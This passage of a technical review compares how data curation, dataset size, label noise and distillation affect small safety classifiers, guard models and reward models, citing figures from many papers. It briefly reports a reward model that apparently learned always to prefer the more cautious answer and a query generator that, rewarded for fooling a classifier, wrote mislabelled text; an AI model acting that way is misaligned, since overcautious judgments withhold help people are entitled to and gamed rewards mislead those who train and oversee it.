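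Across the five models, choosing posts by clustering instead of at random raised F1 by an average of about 3.8 points, both with and without five GPT-3.5 variations of each labelled post. The effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 9.2. The best model gained almost nothing from clustering without the variations (64.3 compared with 64.2) but gained 4.4 points with them (71.6 compared with 67.2), a difference that doesn't appear in the average across models. Each method chose its posts only once, so luck could account for some of the spread.

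The best model probably benefited mostly in the rare categories. With the variations included, its accuracy rose only from 78.9% to 79.5%, while its F1, which here gives every category equal weight, rose by 4.4 points. The clustered training set contained 30 texts about emergencies, compared with 12 in the random one. The gains were much smaller than OpenAI's, partly because active learning is most useful when the target is so rare that random picking finds almost nothing. This pool was drawn from forums about people's problems, where random picking already finds plenty of relevant posts.

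The benefits of active learning can also run out quickly. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) trained a classifier for toxic comments on 50 random examples, then added the five with the most uncertain predictions in each round. Improvement levelled off after about 19 rounds, or 145 labels in total. GPT supplied those labels, so the classifier was trained to reproduce GPT's judgments rather than people's.

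A different approach scores training examples by their expected effect on the model. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes guard models that judge whether an AI agent did anything unsafe during a task. For a small set of target cases, the researchers wrote one verdict that identifies the risk and one that misses it. They calculated which small change to the model's parameters would make the correct verdict more likely relative to the wrong one. They scored every training example by how closely its effect on the parameters matched that change, and kept roughly the top 1,000.

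With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 72.4% accuracy on ATBench, a set of 1,000 recorded agent tasks. The same base model scored 45.9% without it, and GPT-5.4, which wrote the explanations in the training data, scored 73.7%. The training helped, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from selecting the examples. Measuring that would require training the same model once on 1,000 random examples from the pool and once on the whole pool.

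### How performance grows with the number of examples

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured how a guard model improves as its training set grows. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on random subsets of WildGuardMix, a public dataset with about 87,000 training examples. They trained it to reason before giving a verdict, using an explanation of each label written by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. The table shows average F1 over several safety benchmarks.

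| Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 0.774 |
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Full dataset | 0.841 |

The steepest gains came between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and examples beyond 5,000 added almost nothing. Because the subsets were random, this shows that most of a large safety dataset can be redundant even without careful selection, but it isn't evidence that curation works. As the first row shows, the model was already a fairly good classifier before any fine-tuning, and the full dataset added only 0.067.

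The steep part of the curve is also partly an effect of training time. Sreedhar and colleagues trained each model for five passes over its subset, so the one with 500 examples had a tenth as many training steps as the one with 5,000. When they trained on 500 examples for 50 passes, which makes the number of steps equal, F1 rose to 0.828. With equal training steps, ten times as much data raised F1 by only about 0.012.

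Training procedure can also confound comparisons of datasets. *SafeVision* (2025) tested a 2-billion-parameter model that classifies harmful images. The model scored 73.4% when trained on an older dataset with a new training procedure, and 63.1% when trained on a new dataset without that procedure. It did best with the new dataset and the new procedure together, so comparing only the first two scores could wrongly suggest that the older dataset was better.

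The average score in the table doesn't show that adding WildGuardMix examples kept improving results on WildGuardMix's own test prompts after it had stopped helping on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. On the WildGuardMix prompts, F1 rose from 0.852 with 500 examples (trained for 50 passes) to 0.869 with 5,000 and 0.882 with the full dataset. On ToxicChat, it rose from 0.732 to 0.750, then fell to 0.725.

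Sreedhar and colleagues also tried to make better use of the remaining data. They had a trained guard model classify each example four times, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They treated examples it got right two or three times as hard, and left out those it got right less often, which are more likely to be mislabelled. A second round of training with extra copies of the hard examples raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.848, though the extra training might account for some of this small gain.

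Much smaller training sets can be enough when the classifier is very simple. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) pruned the upper layers of a language model and trained a linear classifier on the output of the remaining layers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model and only 15 labelled examples, they reached an F1 of 0.87 on harmful content, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o. With more examples, the score rose to 0.95.

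That result probably overstates how easy the task is. All the unsafe texts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, so the classifier could succeed by learning to tell the two datasets apart. Questions written to test a chatbot's safety look different from everyday chat even when their subject is harmless. GPT-4o had no examples from either dataset, so it could not use this shortcut. A fairer test would take safe and unsafe texts from the same source.

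Some evidence favors larger datasets. *TRACE* (2026) compares two guard models fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter base, one on 1.19 million examples and the other on 2.80 million. The second had higher F1 scores on both written-out reasoning and final answers. But different developers built the two models, and *TRACE* calls the result suggestive because label quality and training details could also explain it. The result also does not contradict the curve that Sreedhar and colleagues found, since random examples from one dataset may stop helping after 5,000 while examples from a new source, or for a new task, still improve the model.

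### Data that match the job

A small dataset from the setting where a classifier will be used can help more than a large one from elsewhere. OpenAI tested classifiers on its own traffic and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hateful content and 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 carefully designed synthetic examples raised these scores to 0.551 and 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised them to 0.843 and 0.621.

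*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a classifier for the Singapore government. People in Singapore often mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and use slang that general-purpose guard models miss. The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3% when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5% when trained on both. The amount of data might explain part of the gap between the first two scores, since local texts outnumber public English ones by about six to one in the final training set of 26,207 texts.

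Some additions made the classifier worse. Tan and colleagues used a language model to translate the local comments into Malay and Tamil. On one Tamil test, F1 fell from 50.9% with the original comments to 23.1% with the translations added. They suspect that the translations lost much of the toxicity, which would make many of the labels wrong. They also dropped Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, because it reduced performance. But Sreedhar and colleagues trained a guard model on the same dataset and got slightly better average results than with WildGuardMix, so a dataset's usefulness depends on what the classifier has to do.

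LionGuard 2 also comes close to supporting claim 2. Its trainable part has 0.85 million parameters. In an early test, it scored 82.9% on the developers' own test set, while a fine-tuned guard model with 8 billion parameters scored 82.1%. On a public Singaporean benchmark, the larger model scored higher, 89.8% to 85.8%. Retraining LionGuard 2 took one minute on an ordinary processor, while retraining the larger model took 16 hours on a specialised chip.

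But the 0.85-million-parameter classifier takes its input from the embeddings of a much larger OpenAI model, whose size is not public. When Tan and colleagues kept the training data and replaced only the embedding model, F1 on the Singaporean benchmark fell from 88.1% to 64.2% or less, so good local data were not enough without good embeddings. Retraining the classifier takes very little compute, but each message still has to go through the larger model.

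*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison of datasets. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on three datasets and measured each version's F1 score on all three.

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
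| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on its own test set, about 6 to 13 points ahead of the next best. These differences are much larger than the gain from using more than 5,000 examples in the experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues. The datasets use different definitions of harm as well as different texts, so some of the gap reflects disagreement about which label is correct.

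Swapping data sources matters much less when they cover the same task. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes guard models for AI agents, compares training on two sources separately and together. Using both was best at every model size, but the differences were only one or two points.

### Deduplication

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of deduplicating a harm classifier's training data. Such an experiment would train the same model with and without near-copies in the data and keep everything else fixed, including the number of training steps.

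Tan and colleagues compared the embeddings of their texts and removed near-duplicates above a similarity threshold set at the 95th percentile. They also applied four other filters, which set the ratio of local to English texts, discarded texts on which three language models disagreed about the label, balanced the categories of harm, and reduced the number of safe texts. Their results don't show what deduplication contributed.

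The closest evidence concerns repeated phrases. OpenAI's classifier sometimes flagged the words "all immigrants" on their own as hateful, and 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. Markov and colleagues dealt with such errors mainly by adding examples, such as harmless sentences built on the same template as hateful ones. They also weighted each group of similar traffic by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another counted only ten times as much. This weighting is a compromise between keeping every copy and keeping one, but they didn't test it separately either.

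## Experiments that change the preference data of reward models

These experiments change which preference pairs a reward model trains on, or which answer in each pair is labeled as better. The best known come from Skywork AI, a Chinese company that curated 80,000 public pairs in 2024 and 26 million in 2025.

### A small dataset against larger ones

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter model on three datasets. The datasets were an existing public mixture of 700,000 pairs, a collection of 378,000 pairs from seven other public datasets, and the 80,000 pairs that remained after filtering that collection. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

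| Training pairs | 8B model, average | 8B model, safety | 27B model, average | 27B model, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (existing mixture) | 86.9 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| 378,000 (new collection) | 91.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| 80,000 (filtered) | 92.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 92.0 |

Most of the improvement came from switching sources. Replacing the 700,000 pairs with the 378,000 raised the averages by 4.9 and 4.5 points. Filtering removed four-fifths of the data and added 0.7 and 1.2 points, but the small model's safety score fell by 0.9 points.

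Claim 2 holds on this benchmark, since the small model with filtered data (92.5) beats the large one with the existing mixture (88.1). The large model scores only about a point higher than the small one when both use the same dataset, which comes close to supporting claim 3. However, the two models belong to different families, Llama and Gemma, and scores above 90 leave little room for a larger model to score much higher.

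The filter relied mainly on scores from another reward model, ArmoRM. About 93% of the 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a group of datasets written by language models, and each pair came with ArmoRM scores. The researchers kept the top-scoring 30% of the maths and coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. ArmoRM often rated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model above those of 70-billion-parameter models, so the researchers lowered the smaller model's scores by hand.

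They built the safety pairs from WildGuardMix, marking refusals as better for harmful prompts and helpful answers as better for harmless ones. An early version of the reward model already judged ordinary pairs well, so they dropped those. Adding all the adversarial pairs, which contain prompts designed to confuse a safety system, hurt general performance more than it helped safety, so they kept only the roughly 6,700 that an earlier version had judged correctly. This rule removes mislabelled pairs, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that the model misjudged, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

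The advantage of the small dataset depends on the benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, later tested many public reward models on seven benchmarks. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 pairs scored 8 points higher than a Llama model of the same size trained on the 700,000-pair mixture. Its lead was 10 points on the successor benchmark, RewardBench 2. On the other five benchmarks, the two models averaged 65.1 and 65.0. Some of the 80,000 pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts, but removing about 5,000 of them slightly raised the scores.

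The same team also trained a reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets. The best of these models averaged 69.4 across the seven benchmarks, while a model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9. Training only on Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) pairs gave 44.8. That model matched human votes on ordinary chatbot answers only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. It may have learned to always prefer the more cautious answer.

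A small specialised dataset can still be the better choice for judging safety alone. Shen and colleagues got their best results on RewardBench's safety questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. Training on 10,000 of its pairs gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's broader collection. PKU-SafeRLHF was also the least redundant of the four datasets they studied. Their models needed at least half of it to reach 95% of their final accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF.

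### Flipped labels

Another result from Shen and colleagues seems to weaken the case for cleaning preference data. They swapped the winning and losing answers in a random 30% of the training pairs, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy.

As with classifiers, random label errors preserve the ranking if there is enough data and fewer than half the labels are wrong, but they reduce the reward model's confidence. If 90% of people prefer answer A, flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves 66% of the labels favouring A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score gap falls from 2.2 to about 0.7, but A still scores higher. Shen and colleagues found this pattern, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels.

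Reporting results as a percentage of peak accuracy understates the damage, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, then 79% of the peak is about 55%, and the model has lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. At the other end of the range, 95% of the peak is 66.5%, a loss of about a sixth of that advantage.

The largest base model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama, had some of the worst accuracy losses. With 30% of the labels flipped, it kept 79% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF and 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters kept about 90% and 93%. A larger model may be better at memorising wrong labels, but size isn't the whole explanation, because a chat-tuned version of the same Llama model kept 93% and 91%.

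Random flips are also easier to tolerate than the errors in real datasets, which often follow patterns. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by preference strength, a measure of how strongly trained reward models support the recorded choice. The weakest 20% significantly harmed a new reward model's accuracy, and flipping their labels improved it. The strongest pairs were also a problem, because a reward model trained on them quickly fitted the data by learning surface patterns. This is a reason to be cautious about Lin and colleagues' advice to keep only pairs with large gaps.

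Two other papers tested label errors with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the pairs where its model disagreed with the human label, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. Chatbots trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of an error depend on the pair, and standard DPO lost performance quickly as errors became more common. Because DPO updates the chatbot directly, these results don't show how much accuracy a reward model would lose, but they suggest that the tolerance Shen and colleagues measured can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of error or other training methods.

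### How Skywork-Reward-V2 selected 26 million pairs

The V2 project, published as *Human-AI Curation Synergy* at ICLR 2026, began with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. The researchers removed exact duplicates before curation.

In the first stage, people and language models labelled up to a million pairs over eight rounds, starting from the 80,000-pair set without the pairs that overlapped with RewardBench. Before anyone judged a pair, a language model described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and how to judge that pair. Annotators corrected this description and chose the better answer. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots, but had to make the final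 choice themselves.

The researchers called the resulting human labels "gold" and labels from language models "silver". Each round had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, search the pool for similar pairs. If the reward model got the gold pair wrong, the search returns up to eight. If it got the pair right with probability p, the search returns 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
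3. Have several language models label the new pairs. Each model sees similar gold pairs with their human labels and judges the new pair several times, and the researchers combine the verdicts.

This search targets pairs that resemble known mistakes, whereas OpenAI's active learning relied mostly on the classifier's own scores. The search can therefore also find cases that the model confidently gets wrong.

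Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. At that rate, they would have labelled about 100,000 pairs. They discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better, and prioritized objective and uncontroversial choices. The final dataset may therefore contain few close calls about safety, such as how much detail to give when answering a question about drugs.

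The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers took the best reward model from the first stage and trained another only on gold labels. They kept a pair if the gold-trained model agreed with the pair's original label and either the first-stage model or the language models also agreed with it. This filter kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

To check the filter, the researchers had people judge a sample of pairs. They agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals. With two of the researchers' 2024 reward models as the filter instead, those figures were 71% and 60%. If the rates for the V2 filter apply to the full collection, about 41% of the original 40 million labels were wrong, and about 14% of the labels in the curated set are still wrong.

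### Which parts of the curation helped

Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model above its starting score. Random label errors can't easily explain this. If 41% of the labels were wrong at random, 12 million pairs would be equivalent to about 390,000 correctly labelled ones by the 1/(1 − 2p)² formula, which is several times the size of the starting set. It is more likely that many of the errors followed a pattern, such as favouring longer answers, or that the added pairs had little to do with the skills the benchmarks test.

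Curation made the same source of data useful. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eight rounds of the first stage. The starting model scored 70.0 without filtering and 71.0 with it.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pairs and labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, with no human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 74.5 |
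| Filtered with human labels and guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the researchers only removed pairs, and 8.5 when they also flipped the labels of the rejected pairs. Flipping labels helps only if most of them are wrong, so it helps more when the filter is more accurate. In the final version, adding flipped pairs from the discarded pool to the 26 million pairs raised the best model's average across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

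The researchers had the resources to test the method's parts separately only in the first round. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while human curation raised the starting model's score by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their curation by 0.9 points.

A separate test varied the information and tools available to annotators. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Curation by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4, and also giving them the language model's description of each pair raised it to 72.1. The full procedure, with search engines and chatbots, reached 74.2. Each method used a different subset of the data, and models trained on the three subsets before curation differed by up to 0.6 points. The first gain of 0.4 points may therefore be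 due to chance, but the full procedure's gain of 3.2 points is too large to explain that way.

"Human curation" in this project means people working with search engines, written guidelines and AI assistance. On objective questions, annotators without AI tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and language models shown similar human-labelled pairs 93%. People using these tools also produced the gold labels, so the comparison favours the methods closest to that procedure. The weak result for AI-only curation applies mainly to models from 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models over the full dataset, and today's models might do considerably better.

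Automatic curation has worked in another setting. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with a language model and a reward model. In four of them, the reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of the pairs. Some of the mismatches are probably the reward model's mistakes. When Skywork checked labels that its 2024 reward models had reversed, people agreed with only about 60% of the reversals.

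Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture of 190,000 pairs from the five datasets, 30% smaller than the best of them. Eight chatbots trained on it with DPO all scored higher on average than when trained on that larger dataset. But strict filtering produced little of this gain. For a Llama model, the best original dataset gave an average of 53.96, and a first version of the mixture, with 170,000 well-written prompts and consistent preferences, raised it only to 54.16. Adding about 20,000 pairs, mostly about maths and code, raised it to 56.04. The last 3,000 of these had somewhat lower-quality prompts, so covering enough tasks mattered more than keeping only the cleanest examples. This is evidence for claim 1, but the benchmarks measured knowledge, reasoning and coding, and Djuhera and colleagues trained no reward models.

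Skywork's own evidence for claim 1 is a checkpoint from a training run. After training on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, an 8-billion-parameter model had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. However, producing those 290,000 pairs took months of human labelling and several rounds of training. More curated data continued to raise the average. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, reached 86, compared with about 73 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

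### Model size and safety in the V2 series

Liu and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the 26 million pairs. They report that their 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average (claim 2). The safety results are less favourable. In the table, RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the right answer from several, and the last column shows accuracy on the best-of-N harmlessness questions in RMB, another benchmark.

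| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Safety, RewardBench 2 | Harmlessness, RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Qwen, 0.6B | 70.9 | 84.4 | 69.1 |
| V2 Qwen, 1.7B | 75.2 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| V2 Qwen, 4B | 77.8 | 92.2 | 75.1 |
| V2 Qwen, 8B | 79.3 | 94.0 | 75.8 |
| V2 Llama, 1B | 72.3 | 87.3 | 73.2 |
| V2 Llama, 3B | 77.1 | 93.1 | 76.2 |
| V2 Llama, 8B | 85.8 | 96.7 | 82.8 |
| Skywork's 2024 Gemma, 27B | 71.2 | 96.9 | 59.9 |
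| INF-ORM Llama, 70B | 73.8 | 96.4 | not reported |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model leads the 70-billion-parameter one by 1.4 points on average, but it gets 10.9% of the RewardBench 2 safety questions wrong, compared with 3.6% for the larger model. Only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model matches the older large models on safety. Skywork's 2024 Llama model, with 8 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs, scored 93.3 on safety, slightly above every V2 model with 4 billion parameters or fewer. A model can therefore gain a lot on average from curated data and still have a weaker safety score.

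Claim 3 does not hold within the series. Liu and colleagues trained all of these models on the same curated data, but the larger models made fewer safety errors. The safety error rate falls from 15.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 6.0% for the largest, and from 12.7% for the smallest Llama model to 3.3% for the largest. They expected a 70-billion-parameter model to do better still, but didn't train one because of the cost.

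Small models do much better on RMB. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 69.1 on harmlessness, ahead of GPT-4o at 68.2 and Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model at 59.9. The older model had the best score on RewardBench 2, so its low score on RMB shows how much results depend on how a benchmark defines a safe answer. RMB's labels are based on GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked. Since GPT-4o helped to label the V2 data, some of the V2 models' advantage may come from learning similar judgments. Size also helps on RMB, where the largest Llama model scored almost 10 points higher than the smallest.

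The smallest models looked weaker on an internal test of agreement with human labels than on the seven benchmarks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 on the internal test and GPT-4o scored 74.3, although the small model leads GPT-4o by nearly 5 points across the benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.6 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 81.2.

The choice of base model can matter as much as its size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models were trained on the same pairs, but Llama scored 6.5 points higher on average. Doubling the Qwen model from 4 to 8 billion parameters added only 1.5 points. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found a difference between base models of equal size. Trained on the same 82,000 preference pairs, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 91.7 on RewardBench, while the older Qwen2.5 model scored 93.2.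 The researchers suggest that Qwen3's training had concentrated on maths and code at the expense of general human preferences.

INF-ORM's training data also complicate the comparison with 70-billion-parameter models because, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), they share a lineage with Skywork's 2024 dataset. The V2 comparison therefore sets a small model trained on new data against a large one trained on older, Skywork-related data, and does not show how a large model trained on the new data would perform.

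Judging code remained difficult for the small reward models. On the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard pairs with a known correct answer, the best model trained only on the 26 million curated pairs scored 78.6. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from early 2025, scored 92.9 and 100. The coding test seems to have only about 42 pairs, since scores move in steps of about 2.4 points, but o3-mini also led by 14 points on the reasoning questions. A reward model that gives a score immediately cannot work through a program before judging it.

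Combining the verdicts of all the language models that helped label the data gave an average score of 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's 85.8. The small model can therefore replace a very expensive group of judges on many tasks. But the group scored 87.8 on JudgeBench and the small model only 80.0, so the small model lacks some of the group's ability to check difficult answers.

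### Style bias and later tests

RM-Bench separates a preference for good answers from a preference for good presentation by including hard pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 chose correctly in only 42.1% of these pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), by another group, partially replicates this result with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the same dataset of roughly 80,000 pairs. The smaller model scored 42.4% on the hard pairs and 66.9% overall, compared with 67.6% overall for the larger one. Tripling the size of a model from the same family did almost nothing to correct the bias toward style.

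Changing the data had a much larger effect. When Liu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the V2 mixture, it scored 86.1% overall. This is strong evidence for claim 2 on this benchmark, although different groups trained the models and the V2 mixture is more than 300 times as large as the 2024 dataset. Model size still mattered with the better data. On the hard pairs, accuracy rose from 54.8% for the smallest V2 Qwen model to 70.1% for the largest, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 86.5%.

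A reward model that passes RM-Bench can still have other biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and reports that biases persist in such models. Three of the five were from the V2 series, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* examined social biases in another group of five, including Skywork's 2024 Llama model, and found that models with stronger benchmark results were not always less biased. Both papers studied finished models, so they can't show which biases came from the preference pairs and which came from the underlying language models.

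## Experiments in which a large model writes or labels the data for a small one

Expert labels are slow and costly to collect, so many developers have a large model label, or even write, the training data for a small one. Skywork, for example, had a large model label most of its 26 million pairs. This practice makes it harder to tell whether curation has replaced scale.

### How a teacher passes on its judgment

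In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. If the teacher gives a message a 70% probability of being harmful, the student can learn from the verdict "harmful" (a hard label) or from the figure of 0.7 (a soft label), which preserves the teacher's doubt. When the dataset already has labels of its own, developers often combine the two sources:

$$\text{penalty} = (1-\lambda)\times(\text{distance from the teacher's verdict}) + \lambda\times(\text{penalty for missing the dataset's label})$$

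At λ = 0 the student learns only from the teacher, and at λ = 1 it ignores the teacher.

### HarmAug

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) used Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher for DeBERTa, a text classifier with 435 million. They started from WildGuardMix but found its harmful requests too similar to one another, so they had a 2-billion-parameter language model write 100,000 more. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request. The teacher labelled each request alone and with each answer, which made 300,000 new examples. They set λ to 0.5 and found that hard labels worked better than soft ones.

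The table shows averages over four benchmarks. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8B | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Student, plain distillation | 435M | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student, plus copies with words swapped or deleted | 435M | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Student, plus generated examples | 435M | 0.736 | 0.836 |
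| Smaller student, plus generated examples | 184M | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| Smaller student, plus generated examples | 142M | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| Smaller student, plus generated examples | 71M | 0.644 | 0.759 |

The generated examples raised the student's AUPRC by 0.040, several times the variation between training runs. F1 rose by 0.008, which is about the size of that variation. Nearly all the improvement in AUPRC came on OpenAI's moderation data (0.787 to 0.879) and ToxicChat (0.684 to 0.755), while the score on WildGuardMix's own test prompts barely changed. The new examples mainly helped the student with text unlike its original training data.

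The student's lead over its teacher comes entirely from ToxicChat, where the teacher's AUPRC is only 0.482. On the other three benchmarks, the student averages 0.863 to the teacher's 0.867, still a good result for a model that costs about a quarter as much to run.

Among students trained with the same generated data, each increase in size improved both AUPRC and F1, so claim 3 fails here. The 142-million-parameter student trained with generated examples has the same AUPRC as the 435-million-parameter student trained without them, but a much lower F1, so claim 2 holds only for AUPRC.

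### Google's classifier for search advertisements

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google classifier for ads that are offensive only when shown with particular searches. An ad for a "night out dress" is harmless by itself but offensive when shown to someone searching for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation.

Offensive pairs of searches and ads are rare, so Google took ads that people had labelled offensive and searched for others with similar images or landing pages. It fine-tuned a Gemini model on human labels, including several thousand for borderline cases found this way. The Gemini model then labelled billions of search–ad pairs, and Google trained a much smaller model on those labels alone.

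On a test set labelled by people, the student's AUPRC was more than double that of Google's earlier classifier. In a live test, it reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% at the same false-positive rate. The earlier classifier learned only from human labels but also had a simpler design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution. Kumar and colleagues do report, without giving figures, that making the earlier model more complex couldn't make up for noisy labels, and that deeper versions often assigned higher confidence to their mistakes.

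### A guard model trained on synthetic queries

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan et al., July 2025) describes a 300-million-parameter guard model from Apple. A much larger language model wrote up to a million queries for it, half safe and half unsafe. Most were new, and a fifth were paraphrases of existing ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed original examples that the small model kept getting wrong during training, since many of these were probably mislabelled, and added no new data.

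| Training data | OpenAI data, F1 / AUPRC | ToxicChat, F1 / AUPRC | WildGuardMix, F1 / AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.632 / 0.702 | 0.492 / 0.442 | 0.829 / 0.899 |
| Original, cleaned | 0.648 / 0.694 | 0.589 / 0.434 | 0.867 / 0.931 |
| Original plus 100,000 synthetic | 0.627 / 0.697 | 0.589 / 0.666 | 0.776 / 0.862 |
| Original plus 1 million synthetic | 0.647 / 0.746 | 0.554 / 0.565 | 0.855 / 0.890 |

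More synthetic data was not always better. On ToxicChat, 100,000 synthetic queries raised AUPRC from 0.442 to 0.666, but a million raised it only to 0.565. Ilin and colleagues then kept only the synthetic queries whose embeddings resembled those of real ToxicChat examples, and AUPRC rose to 0.79. This result supports claim 1, although a filter that favours text resembling one benchmark may not help on other traffic.

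Labels on synthetic text can also be wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate. The researchers trained a generator with rewards for writing queries that the classifier misjudged. The generator learned to write unsafe queries when asked for safe ones, and vice versa, so the labels no longer matched the text. After two rounds of this training, the classifier's AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.783 to 0.694. OpenAI had the same problem on a smaller scale when it assumed that GPT-3's texts matched their prompts.

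The evidence that this small model beats larger ones is weak. Ilin and colleagues compare their WildGuardMix scores with those in *HarmAug*, but they tested their model on prompts alone, whereas the *HarmAug* scores are for prompts with answers. On OpenAI's data, where both papers test prompts alone, Llama Guard 3 is well ahead of the small model, with an AUPRC of 0.887. Ilin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same original data as the small one, and it did slightly worse. But both models had an F1 below 0.25 on ToxicChat in that test, which suggests that the training went badly.

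### Has the scale only moved?

A sceptic could argue that developers who use distillation still need a large model, but use it to produce data instead of running it in deployment. The HarmAug student runs on its own, but an 8-billion-parameter model had to label its examples first, and Google's small classifier would not exist without Gemini.

Defenders of distillation can reply that the developer pays for the teacher only once. Lee and colleagues needed 300,000 verdicts from their teacher on generated examples. A large guard model screening a million chatbot messages a day would have to give that many in just over seven hours. Google's student screens about 100 billion pairs a day, far more than the teacher could label at a reasonable cost. People also still set the policy, since Gemini learned from human labels what counts as offensive.

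Google regularly retrains its small student model on fresh data and has the large teacher model rescore samples of live traffic to check it, so the cost of running the teacher continues after the initial labeling. How much the teacher determines the safety policy depends on the project. Lee and colleagues used a finished guard model as their teacher, so its interpretation of harm shaped the labels on all the generated examples.

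Whether the teacher has to be large is harder to settle, because none of the three papers compares a strong teacher with a weak one. Their other experiments give partial answers:

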